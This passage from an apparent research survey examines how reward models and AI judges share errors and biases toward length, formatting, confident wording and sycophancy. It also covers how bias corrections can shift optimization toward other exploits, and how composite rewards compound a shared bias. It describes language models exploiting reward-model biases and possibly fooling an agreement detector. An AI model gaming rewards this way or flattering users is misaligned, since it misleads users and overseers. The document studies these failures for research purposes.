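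People appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three datasets. The comparison favors people, however, because their majority defines the correct answer. If most people misread an item in the same way, their shared error isn't counted.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two larger studies looked at which wrong answers models give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

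These percentages are not estimates of ρ, because two models could fail on mostly different questions and still choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since test writers try to make some wrong options tempting.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to reward modeling because it uses graded scores. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus the researchers' own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's error.

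More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the Helm data, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy are predicted to agree on 74% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, while coming from the same company adds 7 and sharing an architecture adds 8.

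Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. For two models that are right 90% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, so a model split 51% to 49% between two options counts as nearly undecided.

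The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If reward models follow the same pattern, more accurate ones will make fewer errors, but combining them will help less.

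An evaluator can also share errors with the model it evaluates. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

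### Failures common to every model

Selection can favor any response that all the reward models overrate, so the most important number is how often they all fail together. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine this number.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three models all fail on the same item. Suppose each model fails on half of all items, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they fail together on 12.5% of items. If the third fails exactly when just one of the other two fails, the three never fail together. If the third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together on 25% of items.

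Chen then tested whether real models fail together more often than expected from their pairwise correlations. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in the pool failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures is wide, from 1.7 to 3.4. The ratio grew as Chen added models to the pool, so pairwise correlations underestimate shared failures more in larger pools.

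The format of the questions made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice and free-response form. Every model got the same ten questions (12.7%) wrong in free-response form, but at least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. Kohli's judges also chose among two or three options, so Kohli's results may understate how often evaluators fail together on open-ended tasks.

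Even rare shared errors can ruin a large search. In the earlier example, five reward models each overrated 10% of responses independently, and the expected number of responses that all five overrated was 0.125 out of 12,500. Suppose instead that every model overrates the same 0.1% of responses, while each still overrates 10% overall and its other errors remain independent. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.009, and the five are equivalent to 4.8 independent models. But the expected number of responses that all five overrate rises to about 12.6, a hundred times as many. An experiment on 1,000 items could easily miss a correlation that small.

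### From test items to selection

Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, while most of these studies correlate errors across unrelated questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random pick.

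The overall correlation was higher because differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation, 74% in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and a judge whose scores reflect this looks accurate even if it can't identify the best answer to a given prompt. Landesberg found the same gap for all five judges in a smaller test. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

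Part of the loss in the main experiment came from coarse scoring. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Reward models rarely give exact ties, so this loss should be smaller with them.

Error correlations pooled across prompts have the same ambiguity, because they don't separate errors that affect selection from errors that don't. Suppose half the variance of each reward model's error is a prompt-level error, which shifts all its scores for a prompt equally, and the other half varies between responses to the same prompt. If two models share only the prompt-level half, their errors correlate at 0.5, and averaging more such models would shrink the error that affects selection toward zero. If they share only the response-level half, their errors also correlate at 0.5, but averaging doesn't improve selection.

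Kohli's RewardBench result avoids this problem because each item compares two responses to one prompt. However, it measures the correlation between wrong choices, whereas ρ in the earlier formulas is the correlation between errors in scores. The two correlations can differ. Any judge is more likely to choose wrongly when two responses are close in quality, so wrong choices coincide even if the errors in the underlying scores are independent. But reducing a score to a right or wrong choice discards information, which tends to lower the correlation.

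We can estimate the net effect by assuming that quality differences and score errors are normally distributed. If each judge chooses the worse response 10% of the time, independent score errors would produce a correlation of 0.22 between wrong choices. To produce the observed correlation of 0.44, the score errors would have to correlate at about 0.48. This estimate becomes 0.43 if judges are wrong 5% of the time and 0.58 if they are wrong 25% of the time.

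A ρ of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for current judges. Five judges with that correlation are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. In the best-of-16 example, they would cut overstatement by a third, and 83% of the remaining error would be common to all five.

This estimate still comes from responses not optimized against the judges, and optimization could change ρ in either direction. In *Helping or Herding?*, the reward models' scores differed more as training went on, but the models still gave high scores to the same long summaries and lists.

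### Measurements on reward models

There is less evidence about reward models themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how different reward models rank one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. It found that models built on the same base model tend to give similar rankings, even after accounting for how well they do on RewardBench. The paper measured how much the models' scores agree, which doesn't show whether they make the same errors.

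Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and judges to choose among a model's repeated answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. Their method assumes that the evaluators' verdicts are independent of one another once we know whether an answer is correct. Kohli's results make that assumption doubtful, but the method still raised the performance of 70-billion-parameter models by 14.5% compared with taking the first answer. Evaluators with correlated errors can evidently still select well when some of the answers are correct.

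Afrin and Shihab provide the most direct measurement of how strongly reward models' errors are correlated. They used a panel of four reward models from three families: two small DeBERTa models, one model built on Gemma-2B and one built on Mistral-7B. The panel scored responses from two small language models, and a separate Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality. The four reward models were equivalent to an estimated 1.56 independent ones on the first language model's responses and 1.49 on the second's, which implies an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56.

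Each pair of DeBERTa models was equivalent to only 1.1 or 1.2 independent models. The audit included no pair from different families, so it can't show how much of the larger panel's advantage came from mixing families.

Even with an effective number near 1.5, the panel was harder to exploit than one reward model. With best-of-32 selection, overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 standardized units for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by failing to pick the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the single reward model was always the same DeBERTa model and the improvement may reflect the quality of the models added to it.

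The estimate depends heavily on the Llama-based model, because its independent errors would count as errors shared by the panel. For the first language model, the average error variance of the four reward models was about 1.70, and the variance of their mean error was 1.09. If the Llama-based model's independent errors contributed 0.5 to each variance, the true effective number would be 2.0, and if they contributed 0.8, it would be 3.1. Errors that the Llama-based model shares with the panel would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

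A separate test suggests that the choice of reward model used to measure quality matters a great deal. Afrin and Shihab scored the same responses with two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics. On open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models, the correlation was −0.21, so a response that seemed overrated when judged by one model could easily seem underrated when judged by the other.

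## Which biases reward models share, and what happens when one is removed

Researchers test reward models for suspected biases one at a time, because a correlation between the models' errors doesn't show what the models overrate. Most of the evidence concerns a response's length, its formatting, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user. For an ensemble, the direction of a bias matters as much as its size, since averaging cancels a bias only if the members are biased in opposite directions. Reducing a bias that all the members share requires some other correction.

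### Length

Reward models have favored long responses since RLHF was first used on language models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), an early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024), found correlations between reward and length of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.72 on three datasets. Balancing the training data for length lowered the 0.72 correlation to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy on that dataset also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length.

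Longer responses often deserve higher scores because they contain more, so a fair test has to vary length alone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another*, using a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words) for each of a set of grade-school math problems. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. None of the five models they tested did. An older model built on DeBERTa picked correct answers far more often when they were padded. Several newer models picked them less often when they were padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues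 conclude that this can overcorrect.

The same five models lean differently on ordinary responses. Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model and correlated each reward model's scores with length among responses to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Open-ended prompts | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI, on Llama 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |
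| Skywork, on Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |

On open-ended prompts, four of the five reward models tend to score longer responses higher, so averaging their scores would remove little of that preference. On math, the four newer models' scores have small correlations with length, and the signs are mixed, so averaging would nearly cancel them. Some of the open-ended correlation is probably justified, since the content of the responses was not held fixed.

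### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024), the early reference on formatting, found that many preference models favor lists, emojis and similar markers, and that training easily amplifies these preferences. For example, lists came to dominate the dialogue models' responses in *Helping or Herding?* Researchers now measure formatting in finer detail. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, treats bold text as a bias separate from length.

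Whether a preference for formatting is an error depends on what people want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with people's choices, using 100 pairs per feature and three people per pair. The models chose list-like versions 89.5% of the time and padded versions 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, the lowest figure for any feature, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

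Reward models' reliance on style is clearer when style conflicts with human preference. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response even though it had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with people on 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of these comparisons, so four did worse than chance.

This test is deliberately hard. If people usually prefer the longer response, a reward model can raise its overall accuracy by using length as a clue, but it will then fail on these exceptions. Such clues are much less safe under optimization, as Gao and colleagues' example of answer length showed. Lamparth and colleagues note that the top-ranked reward model on RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, averaged 70.1% but scored 89.0% when style favored the better response and 46.6% when it favored the worse one.

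### Expressed confidence

All five models in Fein and colleagues' study favored confident wording. The researchers took questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and compared answers stated plainly with the same answers after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, every model significantly favored the plain version. When the answer was correct, adding the hedge lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often scored a confident wrong answer above the hedged correct one.

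It is reasonable for a reward model to favor confident answers when it can identify them as correct. To test whether the models did this, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. They then checked whether the models favored high confidence mainly on questions they could answer correctly. The relationship was weak at best, with rank correlations of 0.35 for the Skywork model on Llama, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork models on Qwen, and zero for DeBERTa.

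### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question, using only questions that the reward model got right without one. All five models were significantly sycophantic:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
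| AllenAI, on Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, on Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models did better overall, but the AllenAI model was nearly as easy to mislead as DeBERTa. It differed from DeBERTa mainly in accepting almost every correct suggestion.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured the same bias with full written responses. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, which had 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and different architectures. The models are older than most in Fein and colleagues' study.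 The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect an encouraging or assertive style, because they used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response.

They then ran best-of-n with a separate language model. On prompts where agreement had the higher average score, the selected response agreed with the user more often as n grew. On the other prompts it agreed less often. A formula explains both results. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is its rank from 0 to 1, and so

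change in the rate of agreement = n · Cov(agreement, u^(n−1))

Selecting the top-ranked response increases agreement with the user if agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. Suppose their share rises evenly from 40% at the bottom to 60% at the top. A single random response then agrees with the user 50% of the time, and the best of 16 agrees 59%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward sycophancy to the people who compare responses. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their preferences, responses that agree with the user score higher on average than responses that correct the user exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if agreement wins with probability 0.6 on 90% of pairs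 and 0.01 on the rest, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

### What the biases have in common

Shared biases could come from overlapping preference data, habits common among human labelers, the pretrained networks that reward models start from, or AI-written labels. Most studies cannot separate these causes. For instance, all four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study learned from the same dataset, assembled by Skywork, a developer of open reward models.

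That collection contains a plausible source of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The researchers also found that training appears to exaggerate such imbalances. On their rewritten pairs, the five features they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

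Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough separation of base model and training. Two come from Skywork's training pipeline but have different base models. The AllenAI model has the same base as one of them but different training:

| | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | AllenAI, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong suggestion | 24% | 31% | 58% |
| Length correlation, open-ended prompts | +0.07 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
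| Favored confidence tracks correctness | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

For sycophancy and length, changing the training made a larger difference than changing the base model. For confidence, the two models built on Llama are closer to each other. The comparison has only one model of each kind, so it is weak evidence that varying the base model, for example by mixing Llama and Qwen in an ensemble, may do little to reduce sycophancy if all the members learn from the same data. Christian and colleagues did trace lasting differences to base models, but these were in which values a reward model favors.

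Independent evidence suggests that human habits contribute to these biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which an AI annotator told to prefer longer responses reproduced about 57% of the human choices in two large datasets. They also cite work that found raters dislike expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. Shapira and colleagues chose reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback, so AI labels are not necessary for sycophancy.

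Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for using AI feedback or explicit rules instead of human ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results make AI feedback look less promising. Their AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored sycophantic responses about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their sycophantic rewrites mostly added flattery, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with false claims. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may end up with a stronger shared bias.

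### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers can retrain a reward model on better data, but adjusting a finished one is cheaper. Fein and colleagues did this with a linear correction to the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over padded answers and over concise ones, and the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents length. They then replace h with

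h − (p·h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p before the last layer computes the score.

This correction substantially reduced the biases for length and hedging, and in several models the bias for answers in a particular list position. After the hedging correction, the models still favored plain answers on questions they got right, but favored hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the hedging correction. The researchers count this as no significant loss, although their test allowed a drop of up to five points.

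The correction did not work for sycophancy. It could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm, apparently because the reward models represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way. Fein and colleagues also consider sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models too complex for a linear correction. The correlation between style and reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

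The right correction strength also varies between reward models. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between favored confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model on Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one on Llama 8B. Applying one correction at full strength to every member of an ensemble could therefore help some members and damage others.

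Researchers have proposed many other corrections for length bias. ODIN (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that doesn't, and discards the first. According to Lamparth and colleagues, language models trained on the remaining output scored better at a given length in the original tests than those trained on an ordinary reward model, but two later attempts to reproduce this result found no advantage. However, the first attempt compared responses of different lengths, and the second produced a language model worse than its starting point, so its training may have failed. Bu and colleagues (2025) keep the length output but let its weight depend on the prompt, since some questions need long answers.

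Another method, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average size of the overall correlation between score and length on open-ended prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores, the score might rise by 0.3 points per 100 words across all prompts but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words would then penalize longer answers to any given prompt by 0.2 points per 100 words.

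With best-of-64 on math, this method lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' correction reduced the correlation within prompts and raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, the only model with a large length bias on math.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Removing a bias from a reward model may not remove the incentive to exploit that model. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias leads the language model to exploit another without improving true quality.

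Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model on Llama 8B. The reward was the model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, then tested the results on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions that require a written answer (TriviaQA):

| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
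|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. The length penalty shortened responses by a sixth, as intended. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed that the model had become much worse at answering open questions and slightly more confident in its answers. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The penalty caused this damage, since training without it left trivia accuracy and stated confidence at about their original levels.

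Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models already favor confident answers, so the language model moves toward confident wording. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the loss of accuracy accounts for most of the growing gap between them. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers more directly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model rewarded confident answers during training. Of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' test, this was the one whose preference for confident answers best matched its knowledge.

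The size of the harm is also uncertain. With the largest penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Because the penalty adds a second objective, the result resembles the failures of composite rewards, where being brief was an easier way to raise the reward than being correct.

A length penalty could affect sycophancy too, if agreeing responses tend to be shorter. To check, the researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the language model and the post.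 The pattern held in six of the eight models. When they instead classified responses by a separate yes-or-no verdict from the same model, they found no reliable difference in length.

This is a correlation in existing text, and the training experiment did not confirm the danger. When a user objected, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one, and neither change was significant. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study that suggests the opposite relationship, in which a language model that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. The link between the two probably depends on the kind of response, which makes side effects hard to predict.

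### Why a fixed test set can miss substitution

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the benchmark includes every response's true quality. They construct four starting models for which the same correction has four different outcomes, although the test set results are identical in all four cases.

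A simplified version shows why. Suppose a response has three normally distributed features: length, confidence and true quality. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of them, with weight w on length. Under the ideal solution to KL-penalized training, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by λ, the strength of the KL penalty. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of any feature by

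−(w/λ) · Cov(feature, length)

where the covariance is the one among the starting model's own responses. If its longer responses tend to be more hedged, removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident. If its longer responses tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. The possible outcomes are:

| Among the starting model's responses | Length unrelated to confidence | Longer responses more hedged |
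|---|---|---|
| Longer ones are worse | Quality rises, confidence unchanged | Quality rises, confidence rises |
| Longer ones are better | Quality falls, confidence unchanged | Quality falls, confidence rises |

Only the top left outcome is a clean success, and the bottom right one is harmful substitution. With w/λ = 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, quality rises or falls by 0.3 standard deviations. The benchmark's responses come from other sources, so its scores are the same in all four cases.

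A second theorem states that the outcomes can be distinguished by measuring quality and the other features in the outputs of models optimized with and without the correction. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but it is still useful advice because few studies make the measurements.

The first theorem shows that a benchmark can fail, not that benchmarks are usually uninformative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 with results under PPO. The simplified version also suggests an easy precaution, testing the correction on responses from the language model that the developer plans to train. This test would at least show whether that model's longer responses are more hedged or more accurate.

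Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning to see how often researchers take the necessary measurements. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of these two is Fein and colleagues' linear correction, which improved results for four reward models and worsened them for a fifth. Twelve other works reported that the optimized model improved but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on quality after optimization. None of the 30 measured expressed confidence in the optimized model.

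A lack of evidence that a correction worked doesn't show that it failed. The standard is also strict, because a correction must leave every other irrelevant feature unchanged. A developer might accept slightly more formatting in exchange for much better answers.

### The case for correcting biases anyway

*BiasReducer* corrects biases by adjusting the weights of a reward model's last layer. It chooses which biases to correct by how strongly they affect scores on the new data, and it needs no human labels for those data. Correcting one bias raised average accuracy on the style-conflict comparisons by 15.7 percentage points, and correcting several raised it by 18.0. One reward model improved from 20% to 56%, and another from 23% to 40%, which is still worse than chance.

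Liu and colleagues also tested optimization, which answers part of the objection. They ran best-of-n and GRPO on two small language models, using an original and a corrected reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. The corrected reward model led to less unnecessary length and sycophancy at similar quality. They did not measure overconfidence, the side effect in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, so they can't rule out that it increased as the other biases fell.

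Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with added counterexamples, in which the rejected response exaggerated a feature such as length or jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favored lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often.

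Another answer is to make the correction as small as possible. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreeing with a false claim that is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. For a given prompt, it is

λ · log(A/C)

where A is the average of e^(score/λ) over the starting model's agreeing responses and C is the same average over its corrective ones. If A is no larger than C, the penalty is zero. They prove that the resulting model is the closest possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. They have not tested it in training, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the language model might learn to fool.

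This penalty limits side effects but does not eliminate them. It preserves the relative probabilities of any two agreeing responses and of any two corrective ones, so other features can change only through the mix of the two kinds. If agreeing responses are on average 124.5 characters shorter than corrective ones, lowering the rate of agreement from 50% to 30% makes the average response about 25 characters longer. A reviewer who checked only length might mistake this for a new length bias.

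Lamparth and colleagues expect developers to keep making corrections as new biases appear, and they do not argue against this. They recommend testing each correction with best-of-n or a short training run from at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. Even with these tests, the language model may have moved toward some feature that nobody measured.

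An ensemble offers little protection when a language model responds to the removal of one bias by exploiting another that all the reward models share. A developer could remove the length bias from all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, but all five also favor confident wording. If the language model responds by hedging less, their average score will rise.

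## Whether reward models for different objectives make different errors

Reward models trained for different objectives seem less likely to share a bias than models that all score overall quality. A reward model for factual accuracy and one for harmlessness learn from different judgments, so a response that one overrates should get an ordinary score from the other.

This fails if a single feature raises the score for every objective. A longer answer, for example, can look more informative, more careful and more complete. A developer who adds up the scores will count the same bias several times.

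### How a shared bias adds up

Suppose a composite reward is the sum of J scores, each for a different objective, and each score is

score = quality on that objective + L × length + separate error

Length, each quality and the separate error are normally distributed. Length and each quality have a standard deviation of 1, and the separate error has a standard deviation of s. L is how strongly the score depends on length. The qualities are unrelated to one another and to length.

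The J qualities partly cancel when added, so their sum has a standard deviation of √J. Length is the same in every score, so its total contribution has a standard deviation of J·L. Going from one objective to four doubles the quality term and quadruples the length term. The two terms are equal when J = 1/L², which is about 11 objectives for L = 0.3.

The best of 16 responses has a total score 1.766 standard deviations above average, so selection raises length by

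1.766 · J·L / √(J + J²L² + J·s²)

For example, if L = 0.3 and s = 0.5, selecting on one score raises length by 1.766 × 0.3/√1.34, or 0.46 standard deviations, while selecting on four raises it by 1.766 × 1.2/√6.44, or 0.84 standard deviations.

If every two qualities correlate at c, the first J under the root becomes J + J(J−1)c, and the effect fades. If some scores favor short responses, their leans subtract from the others. The last column of the table is in standard deviations of the summed quality:

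| Scores in the sum | Increase in length | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.46 | 1.53 |
| Four, unrelated qualities | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Four, qualities correlated at 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Four, identical qualities | 0.49 | 1.65 |
| Four unrelated, one favors short responses | 0.46 | 1.53 |
| Four unrelated, two favor short responses | 0 | 1.58 |

Four scores with identical qualities are simply an ensemble, and length then rises only slightly, because averaging removes separate error.

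A developer who cares about all four objectives should still prefer the sum to any one score. Selecting on one score raises the total of the four qualities by 1.53 points, while selecting on the sum raises it by 2.78. In both cases, each point of total quality comes with 0.3 standard deviations of extra length. By this measure, using the sum neither dilutes nor concentrates the bias, but the responses selected are longer than those selected on any single score.

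The correlation between the scores would not reveal the shared bias. In the illustration, two scores that measure unrelated qualities correlate at only 0.09/1.34, or about 0.07. They look almost independent, even though the shared bias adds up fastest when the qualities are unrelated.

### What ratings of different qualities have in common

How far real objectives resemble the illustration depends on the data behind them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 people rate 21,362 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, compared with one in the older HelpSteer dataset. The table shows how each attribute correlates with helpfulness:

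| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in the newer data, so separate reward models for the two would behave much like an ensemble. Correct answers are usually more helpful, but raters' general impressions probably add to the overlap. Agreement between two annotators on either attribute was about 0.79, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.92 for an average of three. If a rater's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the correlation could hardly exceed 0.92, which is below the observed 0.94. This check is rough because the agreement statistic isn't quite a correlation.

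The figures for length are more encouraging, and the researchers conclude that verbosity influenced these annotators less than the earlier ones. But stronger language models wrote the newer responses, which may explain part of the difference.

In other ratings, one feature raises several attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) related features of the responses people chose to how well they thought those responses performed. People perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints (coefficient 0.09 for each). Lists and headings went with higher perceived helpfulness (0.07) and creativity (0.06). These effects are small, and longer responses may really contain more facts and viewpoints. But a small effect can grow when several scores share it. With L = 0.09 in the illustration, best-of-16 raises length by 0.14 standard deviations with one score and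 0.28 with four.

AI raters can introduce a common bias too. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They averaged the four ratings into one reward, so any bias common to all four would remain in the average. To keep writing style from serving as a proxy for quality, they drew responses from models of different sizes within the same family.

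A reward model trained on these averages, along with other datasets, agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for a version that used GPT-4's single overall rating. Most of the difference came from one of four test sets. Cui and colleagues note that GPT-4 received four responses together when rating the separate aspects but only one when giving the overall rating, so the benefit may have come from the side-by-side comparison.

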